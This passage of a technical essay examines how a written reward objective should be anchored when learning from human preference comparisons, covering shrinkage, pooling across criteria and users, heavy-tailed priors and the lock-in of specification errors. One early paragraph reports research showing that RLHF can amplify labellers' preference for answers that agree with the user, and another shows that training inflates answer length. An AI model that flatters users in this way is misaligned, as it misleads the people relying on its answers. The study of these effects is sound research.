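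It is hard to say how large the shared errors are in practice, but some are probably not small. Ferrara and colleagues found that when one answer in MultiPref was at least one and a half times as long as the other, people preferred the longer one as often as a reward gap of 0.99 would predict. They then trained a small language model on these judgements with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. The model's answers grew from an average of 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 385. In another experiment, simulated annotators had a planted preference for answers signed with women's names. A model that had used such names half the time ended up using them 96% of the time.

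Some of the preference for length is surely justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of removing the influence of length made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. So 0.99 is better read as an upper limit on the average length bias than as an estimate of it.

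Other shared errors are less well measured. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how the learned reward can pick up labellers' preference for answers that agree with the user, and how optimisation can then amplify it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) presents the hypothesis that stressful working conditions may shift many labellers' judgements in the same direction, but does not measure the effect.

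If the designer knows the direction and size of a bias, they should subtract it instead of tightening the anchor. Ferrara and colleagues do this by fitting a separate bias term for a named feature such as length, which removed about half of the extra length. But they also prove that votes can't be used to determine how much of the labellers' shared preference for length is bias. Lowering every labeller's liking for long answers by 1 while raising the true reward of long answers by 1 changes no predicted vote, so the votes can only be used to tell which labellers like length more than others. By default, the method resolves this by keeping the feature as common as it was in the reference policy, which is itself a kind of anchor. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor a normative decision.

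### Are authors less biased than labellers?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that designers should rely less on observed preferences and more on explicit principles. They draw on survey research, which has identified many errors that larger samples don't remove. Respondents differ from the people whose views matter, and people who refuse to take part may differ from those who accept. Respondents also tend to agree with the statements they read and to favour the first or last option on a list. AI systems add a further problem, because people's preferences may change as they use systems trained on those preferences.

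Rodemann and colleagues also argue that people are better at stating principles than at following them. Most people accept that preferences should be transitive, without cycles, but in experiments they often violate this rule, especially when there are many options. A system that imitated their choices would copy these violations, which a designer can prevent by writing the rule down.

The paper compares two ways of generating text from the same language model. A metric based on similarity to human writing scored one method higher, while a metric built from written criteria (coherence and little repetition) scored the other higher. Human judges agreed with the written criteria, with 66% preferring the second method's text for coherence and 59% for fluency. This shows that imitating human text is a poor way to produce text that people like. But human preferences decided which metric was right,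 so the result doesn't show that written criteria are better than human preferences.

The argument from consistency has a similar gap. Transitivity rules out some sets of preferences but doesn't settle whether A is better than B. Somebody has to judge that from the content, and whoever wrote r0 has biases too. In survey terms, a specification is a sample of one person or one team, chosen for technical skill, answering questions about situations they imagined. They may like confident wording as much as the labellers do. Shapira and colleagues note that when a reward comes from an automatic check such as a unit test, a tilt toward agreeing with the user points to a mistake in the specification.

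Gerber, Green and Kaplan's model assumes that observational studies have a bias of unknown size and that experiments have none. Achen replies that experiments can be biased too, since an experiment on voters in a Michigan primary may be a poor guide to a general election in Louisiana. If both sources have a bias term, their weights depend on which bias is larger. If only experiments have one, and its size is unlimited, the same mathematics implies that we learn nothing from experiments.

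The formula for B already accounts for errors on both sides, with τ² measuring the author's errors and ω² the labellers' shared ones, but it assumes the two are independent. In that case, with τ = ω = 0.5 and unlimited votes, averaging the two sources reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.35. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the author and labellers like the same superficial things, the typical error falls only to 0.47, and no choice of anchor strength can remove the error they share.

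Rodemann and colleagues are right that more data will not correct a biased sample, which is a good reason not to let r0's weight fall to zero automatically. But they don't show that ω is larger than τ, and whether it is probably varies with the subject. Authors have an advantage in judging consistency and facts they can check, while labellers have one in judging how an answer comes across to the reader.

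### Where τ could come from

One way to estimate τ is to compare the gaps that past teams wrote down with later measurements of the true gaps. τ² is the average squared difference between them, minus the contribution from measurement noise if the measurements are noisy. For example, if the squared differences average 0.30 and the noise contributes 0.05, τ² is 0.25 and τ is 0.5.

This requires past specifications that resemble the new one, and more of them than most teams have. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with past trials. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) analyses eight trials of treatments for a spinal disease, in which more than 500 patients received a placebo. The share of these patients who improved ranged from 12% to 37% across the trials. Because the trials differed so much, Neuenschwander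 and colleagues estimated that all those patients were worth only 36 to 38 patients in a new trial.

Even that number was uncertain. Weber and colleagues estimate the spread between the trials on the log-odds scale, the same scale as Bradley–Terry reward gaps, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.87. If a designer were equally unsure about τ, r0's gap could be worth anywhere from 5 to about 2,000 comparisons. Weber and colleagues recommend mixing in a second, much wider prior in case the past turns out to be a bad guide, and they give it a weight of 20% in their worked example.

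The designer can also fit the correction with several values of τ and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) tunes a squared penalty from the comparisons themselves, using a method it calls pairwise empirical Bayes. Either approach needs comparisons on many different gaps because τ describes a spread, and the estimation works best when the designer treats many components of the objective together.

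However, if the held-out votes come from the same labellers, they contain the same shared error, so a correction can score well by reproducing that error rather than finding the true gap. With τ = ω = 0.5, the votes would appear to differ from r0 by about 0.71 on average, even without noise. A designer who mistook this figure for τ would value r0's gap at 8 comparisons instead of 16 and, as data accumulated, would let its weight fall to zero instead of one half. A track record has the same flaw if its "true" gaps come from ordinary labellers.

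Estimating ω therefore requires some cases where the designer knows the right answer. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, demonstrate this with a field experiment on household water use. They kept one hundredth of the data as a small experiment and turned the rest into 99 deliberately biased studies. The small experiment estimated the effect of a letter to households at −1.40, while the full experiment had found −0.48. When they tried to learn the average bias from the biased studies, the estimate stayed at −1.40 but its 95% interval narrowed to between −1.84 and −0.97, which excludes the full experiment's −0.48. They then added calibration studies of a fake treatment that could have no effect, so any apparent effect was bias. This moved the estimate to −0.58.

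For preferences, a calibration case could be the same answer signed with two different names, where the true gap is zero, or a pair of answers that differ in length but that experts have checked are equal in quality. The method of Wu and colleagues requires the biases in calibration cases to come from the same distribution as those in ordinary cases. If labellers recognised a test and judged it more carefully, the designer would underestimate ω and trust the votes too much.

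## Should every part of the objective be held equally tightly?

Some parts of the objective should usually be held more tightly than others. A part can be a criterion such as speed or comfort, a kind of situation, or a group of people. How tightly to anchor each part depends on how much preference data bears on it and how wrong r0 is about it. A designer can measure how noisy each part's data are and adjust its anchor with a simple formula. Finding out where r0 is wrong is harder, but it can matter more than setting the anchor's overall strength.

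### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

A designer can estimate a raw correction for each part of the objective from that part's own comparisons. With no pooling, the designer uses each raw correction unchanged, even if it is based on very few comparisons. With complete pooling, the designer assumes that all parts need the same correction and gives them one common value. With partial pooling, the designer moves each raw correction toward the common value, and moves the noisier ones further. For corrections to r0, the natural common value is zero, which leaves r0 unchanged.

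The shrinkage factor for part i is

Bi = Di / (A + Di)

Di is the variance of the noise in that part's raw correction. A is the average squared size of the specification errors across the parts, and it corresponds to τ² in the case of a single gap. If A is very large, every factor is close to 0 and the designer pools almost nothing. If A is zero, every factor is 1 and r0 is left unchanged. In between, a correction with Di equal to A moves halfway to zero, and one with Di equal to 9A moves nine tenths of the way.

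The designer can estimate A in the same way as τ², by averaging the squared raw corrections of many parts and subtracting the noise. Data about one part therefore affect the anchor on all the others. If r0 is badly wrong about several well-measured parts, the estimate of A rises and the anchor loosens for every part. When every Di is the same, all the parts share a single factor, as in the James–Stein rule.

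### Thirty-six cities

Efron and Morris applied this method to a survey that tested the blood of 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. For each city, they compared the number of positive tests with the number expected from its residents' ages. A rate of .293 means 29.3% more positive tests than expected. The cities had very different sample sizes, so some rates were much noisier than others.

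One city's data were not enough to estimate A. For the city with the highest rate, subtracting the square of the standard error (.304) from the square of the rate (.293) gives a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. Efron and Morris used all 36 cities, giving more weight to those with more precise rates, and estimated A at 0.0122, with a standard error of about 0.004. The cities' true rates therefore typically differed from zero by about .11.

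| City | Raw rate | Standard error | Shrinkage factor | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .293 | .304 | .88 | .035 |
| 2 | .214 | .039 | .10 | .192 |
| 33 | −.296 | .064 | .24 | −.225 |
| 36 | −.665 | .216 | .79 | −.140 |

These values come from a slight variant of the formula. The plain version gives .034 and .190 for the first two cities.

City 1 falls from first place to twelfth, and City 2 takes the lead. City 33 replaces City 36 as the lowest. A single factor for all the cities would have kept the original order. Under the model, the most extreme rates mostly reflect small samples. Nobody knows the true rates, so this example illustrates the method but, unlike the baseball averages, does not test it.

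The formula assumes that A is the same for every city, so a small sample makes a city's measured rate noisier but doesn't make its true rate more likely to be unusual. This assumption can fail for a written objective. Rare situations produce few comparisons, and designers probably think about them less. If so, Di and the typical specification error are both large there, and a designer who uses one A for everything will pull hardest toward r0 where r0 is least reliable.

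### Six criteria, one of them badly wrong

Anchoring every criterion equally tightly can work badly when r0 is far off on just one of them, even if the data are equally good for all. Suppose an objective has six criteria, and r0 is off by 0.2 on five of them and by 3 on the sixth. Comparisons measure the correction to each criterion with a standard error of 0.5.

| Anchor | Total expected squared error |
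|---|---|
| None: raw corrections | 1.50 |
| r0 alone | 9.20 |
| Best common shrinkage factor, 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Factor of 0.86 on five criteria, none on the sixth | 0.42 |

If r0 had been off by only 0.2 on all six criteria, a common factor of 0.86 would have reduced the total error to 0.21. The single bad criterion makes the common anchor so loose that the other five hardly benefit. A designer who checked only the five good criteria and used 0.86 on all six would have a total error of 6.87, more than four times that of the raw data.

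The partial-pooling formula doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts for differences in noise and here the difference is in r0. All six criteria have the same Di, so they get the same factor. If A is the average squared specification error, 1.53, that factor is again 0.14.

It also matters how the errors are distributed across criteria. If r0's squared errors still added up to 9.2 but were equal across the six criteria, each error would be about 1.24, separate anchors would not help, and the best achievable total would be 1.29. Because nearly all the error is in one criterion, releasing that criterion reduces the total by two thirds, which no change in the strength of a common anchor could do.

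One response is to give each group of criteria its own anchor by estimating A separately for, say, the criteria the designer knows well and those the designer guessed at. Each group needs several criteria. The designer should also form the groups before seeing the corrections, because otherwise a criterion can end up in the "badly specified" group because of noise.

Another option is to limit how far shrinkage can move any single estimate, as Efron and Morris proposed. This protects an unusual part even if nobody knows which one it is. In the baseball example, they tried a limit of 0.68 standard errors. This reduced the worst possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of his raw average, while keeping 80% of the theoretical saving. Roberto Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, much closer to his later average of .346. However, the total error for the 18 players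 rose from 5.01 to about 5.8.

With the same limit in the six-criterion example, a factor of 0.86 would leave the sixth criterion with a squared error of about 0.37 instead of 6.69. This limit restricts the pull toward r0, whereas a bounded residual restricts how far the correction can move away from r0.

### Dropping the anchor when the data disagree

In the example, the designer could have spotted the bad criterion because its raw correction would be about six standard errors from zero, while the other five would mostly be within two. This suggests keeping r0 for any part where the comparisons don't significantly contradict it, and using the comparisons alone elsewhere.

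Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, analyse this kind of rule for companies that want to use data from old experiments to make the estimate from a new one more precise. The old experiments tested related but different changes, so their results may be biased for the new question. If the biases and variances were known, using even one biased experiment would reduce the error, for the same reason that a little shrinkage always helps. Since they are unknown, one of their methods merges the old and new data only when the two averages do not differ significantly, and otherwise ignores the old data.

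With very many old experiments, their average has almost no noise, so it behaves like r0. The table applies the paper's formula for this case, with a 10% significance test. Errors are in units of the new data's noise variance.

| Bias of the old data, in standard errors of the new | New data alone | Old data alone | Gate | Best shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
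| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The gate works well against large biases because the test almost always detects them. It does worst with a bias of around two standard errors, which is big enough to do damage but often too small to detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this setting the gate always has a higher error than the better of two simple policies, always using the old data or never using them. A designer doesn't know which policy is better, so the gate can still be a sensible precaution.

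Applying the 10% gate separately to each of the six criteria gives a total error of about 1.00, lower than with any common anchor. A stricter gate, which releases a criterion only beyond three standard errors, reduces the total to 0.51 because it rarely releases the five good criteria by mistake. But if r0 were off by 1.5 on the sixth criterion instead of 3, the stricter gate would fail to release that criterion half the time, and the total error would be about 1.50, no better than using the raw corrections.

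A designer may also have several biased sources, such as specifications written by different teams. If their errors point in different directions, weighting the sources suitably can make the errors cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that weights fitted for this purpose also fit the noise in the new data. In their simulations with a large average bias, both methods that estimated weights did worse than ignoring the old experiments, while the gate's error stayed close to that of using the new data alone.

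### Guarantees for combining biased and unbiased sources

r0 gives the same answer every time, but other cheap sources of guidance contain noise as well as bias. For example, a designer might have a language model make thousands of comparisons and then collect a few hundred from people. The model's comparisons would give a precise but possibly biased estimate of each reward gap. The people's would give a noisy one, which we can assume for now is unbiased.

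Green and Strawderman extended the James–Stein rule to this situation in 1991. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, describe the result. With K quantities and equal noise variance σ² in each unbiased estimate, the method moves the unbiased estimates toward the biased ones by

B = (K − 2)σ² / (sum of squared disagreements between the sources)

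and never by more than 1. For three or more quantities, this has a lower total expected error than the unbiased estimates alone, whatever the biases are. If the biases are tiny, an ordinary average that weights each source by its precision does better. But that average can go wrong without limit as the biases grow, whereas large disagreements make B small.

Rosenman and colleagues extend the method to quantities with unequal noise and unequal importance. If di is the weight that the designer gives to errors in quantity i, the factor becomes

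B = Σ di × Di / Σ di × (disagreement i)²

They prove that this lowers the total weighted error if no single quantity contributes more than a quarter of Σ di × Di, which requires at least four quantities. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an objective with one crucial criterion and a few minor ones. For example, if safety counts ten times as much as each other criterion and all are equally noisy, the guarantee requires at least 30 other criteria.

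A second version gives each quantity its own factor, proportional to its noise variance. This resembles partial pooling when the noise is small compared with A. It beats the unbiased estimates under a similar condition, with squares in place of the weighted variances. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (Rosenman and Miratrix, 2022) notes that in earlier simulations a capped form of this version routinely beat the unbiased estimates even where the condition failed.

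Errors that move together weaken the guarantee. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman and Hunter, 2026) studies trials that compare several treatments with one control group, so a fluke in the control group shifts every estimated effect at once. The same would happen if a designer measured every reward gap from one baseline answer. Rosenman and Hunter prove a guarantee for shrinking every estimate by the same factor, but it requires the total variance to exceed four times the variance in the direction where the errors move together most.

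If all the estimates are equally noisy and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, this requires at least seven estimates. If the correlation is 0.25 or more, no number of estimates is enough. Errors in gaps measured from a shared baseline have a correlation of 0.5 when all the answers' rewards are equally noisy, so these gaps fail the condition. The designer can avoid this by collecting separate comparisons for each gap.

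Rosenman and colleagues also suggest a useful check, which is to work out how small the bias would have to be to justify the chosen amount of shrinkage. For r0, the answer comes from rearranging the partial-pooling formula:

implied A = D × (1 − B) / B

With a noise variance of 0.25, a factor of 0.86 implies a typical specification error of about 0.2. A designer who doesn't believe that r0 is usually that accurate should choose a smaller factor. All these results assume unbiased human comparisons. If labellers share an error, the guarantees apply to estimating what labellers would say on average, which may differ from the true objective.

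### Situations the author had in mind

A designer often knows something about where r0 is likely to be wrong before collecting any comparisons. Inverse reward design, the method in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence, makes use of this. The system asks which true objectives would have led a fairly competent designer to choose r0 for the training scenarios:

P(author writes r0 | true objective r) ∝ exp(k × average true reward, in the training scenarios, of a system that optimises r0)

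Here k measures how reliably the designer picks a reward that leads to good behaviour. Bayes' rule combines this model of the designer with a prior over true objectives. If two possible objectives score behaviour the same way in the training scenarios, their relative plausibility stays about the same, even if they score it completely differently in other situations.

Their main illustration is a robot that travels over grass and dirt in training and later meets lava. Suppose r0 gives no penalty for lava, and there is a prior probability of 10% that the true penalty for crossing it is 100. The designer chose between a reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it. If the training maps contained no lava, both rewards lead to the same behaviour in training, so the designer's choice is no evidence about the true penalty and the probability stays at 10%. The expected penalty for crossing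 is then 10, which justifies any detour with a smaller penalty.

Now suppose the maps did contain lava, and that a robot optimising r0 would cross it even though it could avoid it without losing reward. With k = 0.1, a designer who knew that lava should be penalised would almost never have given it zero weight, so the probability that it should be penalised falls to about 1 in 100,000. The zero in r0 is therefore strong evidence about lava here, although it was no evidence when the maps contained none.

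Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample several plausible true objectives and choose the route with the best worst-case outcome across them. In their gridworld tests, it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss harmless shortcuts.

In terms of anchoring, the method makes A small in familiar situations and large in new ones. But comparisons are often scarce in new situations, so Di is large there too. Suppose A and Di are both 0.04 in ordinary traffic and both 4 in an emergency. The best shrinkage factor is one half in both cases, but the remaining expected squared error is 0.02 in traffic and 2 in the emergency. A designer who passes only the final estimate to the optimiser hides this difference. It would be better to pass on the uncertainty as well, or to collect more comparisons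 about emergencies.

The method also depends on what the designer foresaw. In the traffic example, the designer had the on-ramp in mind but did not foresee that cars would block it. The formula assumes that the designer knew roughly how a system optimising mean speed would behave on that road, so the choice of mean speed would count as evidence that blocking the ramp is acceptable. A safer rule is to trust r0 only on behaviour that the designer has seen or considered, which may be a small part of what is possible even in a familiar place.

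### Pooling across people

People also differ in what they want, and a designer who learns from many users has to decide how far to pool them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) models each user's reward as a population term plus a personal deviation, with a penalty on the size of both. Setting every deviation to zero gives one reward for everyone. Adding a written objective produces three layers:

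reward for person u = r0 + shared correction + personal correction for u

The two corrections need separate anchors. The anchor on the shared correction should depend on how wrong r0 is for people in general, and the anchor on the personal corrections should depend on how much people differ. A designer who thinks r0 suits the average user but users vary widely should hold the shared correction tightly and the personal ones loosely.

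*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) compared complete, partial and no pooling on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trained one reward model on everybody's preferences, then fitted straight lines that convert the model's reward into a person's score. A line's offset reflects how generously the person scores, and its slope reflects how strongly their scores respond to the reward.

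Raj measured the typical error on ratings left out of the fitting for 1,394 people with at least six ratings each. Fitting one line for everyone gave an error of 25.52 points, fitting a separate line for each person gave 23.73, and partial pooling, which pulled each person's line toward the average line, gave 23.33. Partial pooling beat the single line once each person had supplied 5 ratings, while separate lines needed 20 to match the single line. With only 3 ratings per person, partial pooling did worse than the single line, so it isn't safe to use from the start.

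This is good evidence that pooling helps estimate how people use a rating scale, but weak evidence about differences in values. Adjusting the offset alone reduced the error by 7.46%, out of a total reduction of 8.58%, and some of this gain remained even when Raj scrambled the model's rewards. An offset cancels out when one person compares two answers, and a line with a positive slope never changes their order, so the accuracy of predicting which answer a person preferred stayed at 68.34%. On MultiPref, where people answered on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes this gap to the assumption that differences are normally distributed, which doesn't fit such data.

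*P-GenRM* (2026) models differences in taste more directly. It evaluates answers using a few of the user's past choices and a set of prototypes, which are typical users learned from the data. On PRISM, accuracy rose from 65.3% without prototypes to 67.5% with 50, and was 67.2% with 125. Another dataset showed a similar pattern, but the differences were within the margins of error. In Raj's strictest comparison, which held out whole conversations, P-GenRM reduced the rating error by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for partial pooling toward the average person.

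So it may be better to pull people toward others like them than toward everyone. But the groups probably have to be based on people's choices, because Raj found that age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency explained almost none of the differences between people's lines.

### People with unusual preferences

Pooling makes estimates more accurate for typical people but less accurate for unusual ones. Suppose people's true reward gaps vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the variance A is 0.25, and each person makes 16 comparisons, which gives a noise variance of about 0.25 when the choices are close. The shrinkage factor is then one half. Pooling reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.06 for someone exactly at the average, but raises it to 0.63 for someone 1.5 away. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, pooling increases the expected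 error for about 8% of people.

More data from the unusual person reduces this harm quickly. With 160 comparisons instead of 16, pooling adds only about 0.014 to that person's squared error. But the people with the most unusual preferences may also have the least data. Raj warns that if raters from underrepresented populations supply fewer ratings, partial pooling pulls their estimates hardest toward the majority. In the PRISM experiment, partial pooling helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%.

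Giving a minority group its own reward model can serve it worse than pooling its data with everyone else's, because a model trained on a handful of comparisons mostly reflects noise. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) compared separate reward models for two groups with models that shared a layer of learned features. In both cases, they trained a language model to raise the reward of whichever group was worse off. They simulated the groups' preferences, so they knew how well each group actually did.

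One task was to write film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were short and positive. When the minority was 1% of the population, its average score was 0.687 with sharing and 0.590 with separate models, compared with 0.808 for a system given the true rewards. Sharing also gave higher scores than separate models at every larger minority size tested, up to 20%.

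The other task was to solve maths problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short ones and the minority mainly wanted long, step-by-step explanations. Sharing helped minorities of 10% or less. At 10%, the minority scored 0.293 with sharing and 0.194 without. At 15%, separate models did better, scoring 0.317 compared with 0.277 for sharing, and they also did better at 20%.

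This is roughly what we would expect from bias and variance. A larger minority provides enough data to train its own model, while the bias from sharing remains. The exact crossover is uncertain, though, because the separate models scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which more data alone can't explain.

An average over all users can hide such harm, so the designer needs to measure it separately. *PAFO* (2026) identifies minority users without demographic categories, by calculating how often other users agree with each user's choices and selecting the 15% with the least agreement. A designer can then compare the errors for these users with and without pooling, using choices left out of the fitting. If pooling increases the errors, the designer can loosen the anchor for these users or ask them for more comparisons.

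## How does an error in the written objective become permanent?

An error in r0 becomes permanent if the anchor's pull does not weaken as comparisons accumulate, or if the learning procedure rules out the true objective from the start. In either case, no amount of contrary evidence will remove the error. This lock-in depends more on the anchor's shape than on its strength. Enough data will eventually override even a very tight normal prior, but it will never override a bound, even a loose one. Some constraints should be permanent, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

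### The bias that each anchor leaves

Suppose for now that the comparisons are right on average. For one gap, r0 has specification error Δ and the raw correction has noise variance s², which halves when the number of comparisons doubles.

A normal prior with a fixed width τ shrinks the raw correction by the fraction s² / (s² + τ²). This leaves a bias equal to that fraction of Δ, which fades as s² falls. A constant shrinkage factor B leaves a permanent bias of BΔ. A bound c on the correction leaves a permanent bias of |Δ| − c if |Δ| is above c, and no long-run bias otherwise.

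A designer can also add a penalty on the absolute size of the correction, λ|δ|, to the summed preference loss. Its slope is λ at every distance from r0, whereas a squared penalty gets steeper as the correction grows. It moves every large correction back toward r0 by the same amount, λs², so the bias is at most λs² and shrinks with more data.

The table shows the bias that remains under each anchor. The first column uses a noise variance of 0.25, about what 16 comparisons give when opinion is almost evenly split.

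| Anchor | Δ = 2 | Δ = 2, 100 times the data | Δ = 10 | Δ = 10, 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Constant factor, B = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bound, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Absolute-value penalty, λ = 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

A designer who tested the anchors only on the first case could not tell them apart. The bound does worst on large errors but well on small ones. With enough data, it fully corrects an error of 0.9, while the constant factor leaves an error of 0.45. A designer who chooses a bound is therefore assuming that they know how large their own mistakes can be.

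*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) analyses the same bet in economics, where researchers often have a precise estimate that may be biased and a noisy one that isn't. If a researcher assumes a bound on the bias and the true bias exceeds it, the expected squared error grows rapidly and without limit. The same happens with any fixed weight on the possibly biased estimate.

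Anchoring to an objective with even a small fixed error becomes less useful as data accumulate, because the variance that anchoring removes falls in proportion to 1/n. *Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) shows this for a more general problem. For a single reward gap, an r0 that is off by 0.1 is more accurate than an estimate from the data alone only until there are about 400 comparisons.

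### A gap that can move by only 0.5

In the running example, r0 gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, but only 30% of people choose A, which corresponds to a gap of −0.85. Suppose the designer lets the gap move by at most 0.5. The fitted gap then stops at 0.5, which is 1.35 too high, and the system predicts that 62% of people prefer A. It would make the same prediction after 20 comparisons or 20 million, even if everyone chose B.

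Under a normal prior, by contrast, enough votes reverse the preference even when the designer is far more confident. With 30% of votes for A, the preference flips once there are more than 5/τ² votes, which is 500 for τ = 0.1 and 50,000 for τ = 0.01.

A bound of 0.5 lets comparisons overturn r0's ranking of two answers only where r0 scores them less than 0.5 apart. It therefore protects the rankings with the largest differences in reward, whether or not those are the most reliable. The designer also needs to know whether the bound applies to the gap between two answers or to each answer's reward. If it limits the correction to each reward, A can lose 0.5 while B gains 0.5, so the gap can change by 1, which produces an exact tie in this example.

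### Capping the pull instead of the correction

Efron and Morris's limit on how far shrinkage can move an estimate, known as limited translation, works the other way round.

Efron and Morris limit the shift to 0.68 standard errors, so an estimate far from the base is the raw estimate shifted by that amount. Its expected squared error is about 1 + 0.68², or 1.46, times that of the raw estimate, which explains why they found such a low worst case.

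This limit also prevents lock-in. A constant shrinkage factor of one half would keep the gap between A and B at 0.08, so the system would always slightly favour A. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors on the pull, the gap is −0.52 after 20 votes, −0.74 after 200 and −0.81 after 2,000. The limit keeps the estimate close to the data, and the allowed distance shrinks as the standard error falls. A bounded correction instead keeps the estimate within a fixed distance of r0, so the two rules can conflict. After 20 votes, the bound in the example requires a gap of at least 0.5, while the limit requires one of at most −0.52.

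A looser limit did better on the baseball data, keeping 90% of the theoretical reduction in error and giving a total squared error of about 4.5, lower than with ordinary shrinkage. But both limits worsened the largest single error, which was for Thurman Munson. His early average was far below his later one, and the tighter limit lowered his prediction from .244 to .218. A limit keeps unusual estimates from being shrunk as much, even when they are unusual only because of bad luck.

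Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend the method to estimates made up of several numbers, such as a person's intake of several vitamins. They prove that if the true values follow the assumed bell curve, the expected error is a weighted average of the error with full shrinkage and the error with none. Choosing a limit therefore means choosing how much of the reduction in error from full shrinkage to give up. In their three-dimensional example, giving up 10% of that reduction is enough to make the error level off far from the centre, where the error of ordinary shrinkage keeps rising.

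A similar rule works for a single quantity, where Stein's result does not help. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with two estimates of how much an additional newspaper raises voter turnout: a precise but possibly biased estimate of 0.26 percentage points and a noisier one of 0.43. The researcher keeps the precise estimate if the difference between the two is small compared with its standard error. Otherwise, they move the noisy estimate toward the precise one by 0.64 of that standard error, which gives about 0.36. A conventional significance test would not reject the precise estimate, so a researcher relying on it would report 0.26.

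If the precise estimate were unbiased, using it alone would reduce the mean squared error by 59% compared with the noisy estimate, and the two rules that Armstrong and colleagues recommend, including this one, would reduce it by about 40%. If the bias were very large, those two rules would increase the error by between 29% and 39%. The significance test again does worst at a moderate bias, where its error is 75% higher than the noisy estimate's. No rule has a lower error than the noisy estimate at every possible bias.

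### Priors that give way

A designer can get similar behaviour from Bayes' rule by changing the shape of the prior. The pull toward r0 is the slope of the prior's negative logarithm. For a normal prior it is δ/τ², which grows without limit. A double-exponential prior has a constant slope, which makes it equivalent to the absolute-value penalty. For a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, the pull is

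2δ / (γ² + δ²)

where γ sets the width. This rises until δ equals γ and then falls toward zero, so the prior loses influence as the conflict grows.

To compare the three priors, we scale them so that the middle half of each covers the same range as that of a normal prior with τ = 0.5. For a single gap, we can measure each prior's pull in votes. At 1.85, the distance between r0's gap and the voters' gap, the pull is 7.4 votes under the normal prior, 2 under the double-exponential and 1 under the Cauchy. When 6 of 20 people choose A, the most probable gap is 0 under the normal prior, −0.39 under the double-exponential and −0.57 under the Cauchy.

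Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, tried these shapes on the baseball data. For Clemente, who hit .346, the normal prior predicted .290, the double-exponential .304 and the Cauchy .314. The Cauchy prior also reduced the mean squared error over all 18 players by 5%, but that is a small improvement on a dataset that deliberately includes an exceptional player, and Munson's prediction got worse.

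The normal prior did slightly better on two standard scores for comparing models, but the differences were much smaller than their margins of error. So a designer may not be able to choose the prior's shape by checking how well each one predicts held-out data. Introspection doesn't help much either. When the prior and the data conflict, the prior's tails largely determine the answer. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi point out that experts often know roughly where a value should lie and how uncertain they are, but know very little about the tails.

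Heavy tails do little harm when r0 is nearly right. Pericchi and Perez note that heavy-tailed priors shrink estimates more than the normal prior does near the centre. Heavy tails are a problem at intermediate distances, where it is unclear whether r0 is wrong or the data are noisy. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, compared several shapes and found that the heavy-tailed prior most similar to a normal one had the largest influence at these distances. If a prior is made to behave more like a normal one when there is no conflict, the conflict must be larger before the prior's influence starts to fall.

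Gagnon also distinguishes a prior in the wrong place from one that is much too narrow, which happens when a designer is only moderately wrong but extremely confident. Common heavy-tailed priors handle the first problem well but lose influence slowly in the second. A prior with completely flat tails handles both because it has no influence beyond a certain distance. But Gagnon's flat-tailed prior requires at least as many observations as parameters, which rules it out for most neural reward models.

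A mixture prior, which combines a narrow prior with a wide one, is a simpler way to handle overconfidence. Weber and colleagues recommend it, and they interpret the weight on the wide prior as the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant to the new case. Bayes' rule then updates that probability along with the estimate.

For example, suppose the designer gives 80% of the weight to a normal prior with τ = 0.5 and 20% to one with τ = 2. If 6 of 20 people choose A, the weight on the wide prior rises to about 70%, and the average estimate of the gap is −0.54 instead of 0. If 15 of 20 choose A, as r0 roughly predicts, the weight falls to about 8% and the estimate hardly changes, so the protection does little harm when r0 is right. However, the designer has little basis for choosing the wide prior's initial weight and width.

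### Why a conflict doesn't show which side is wrong

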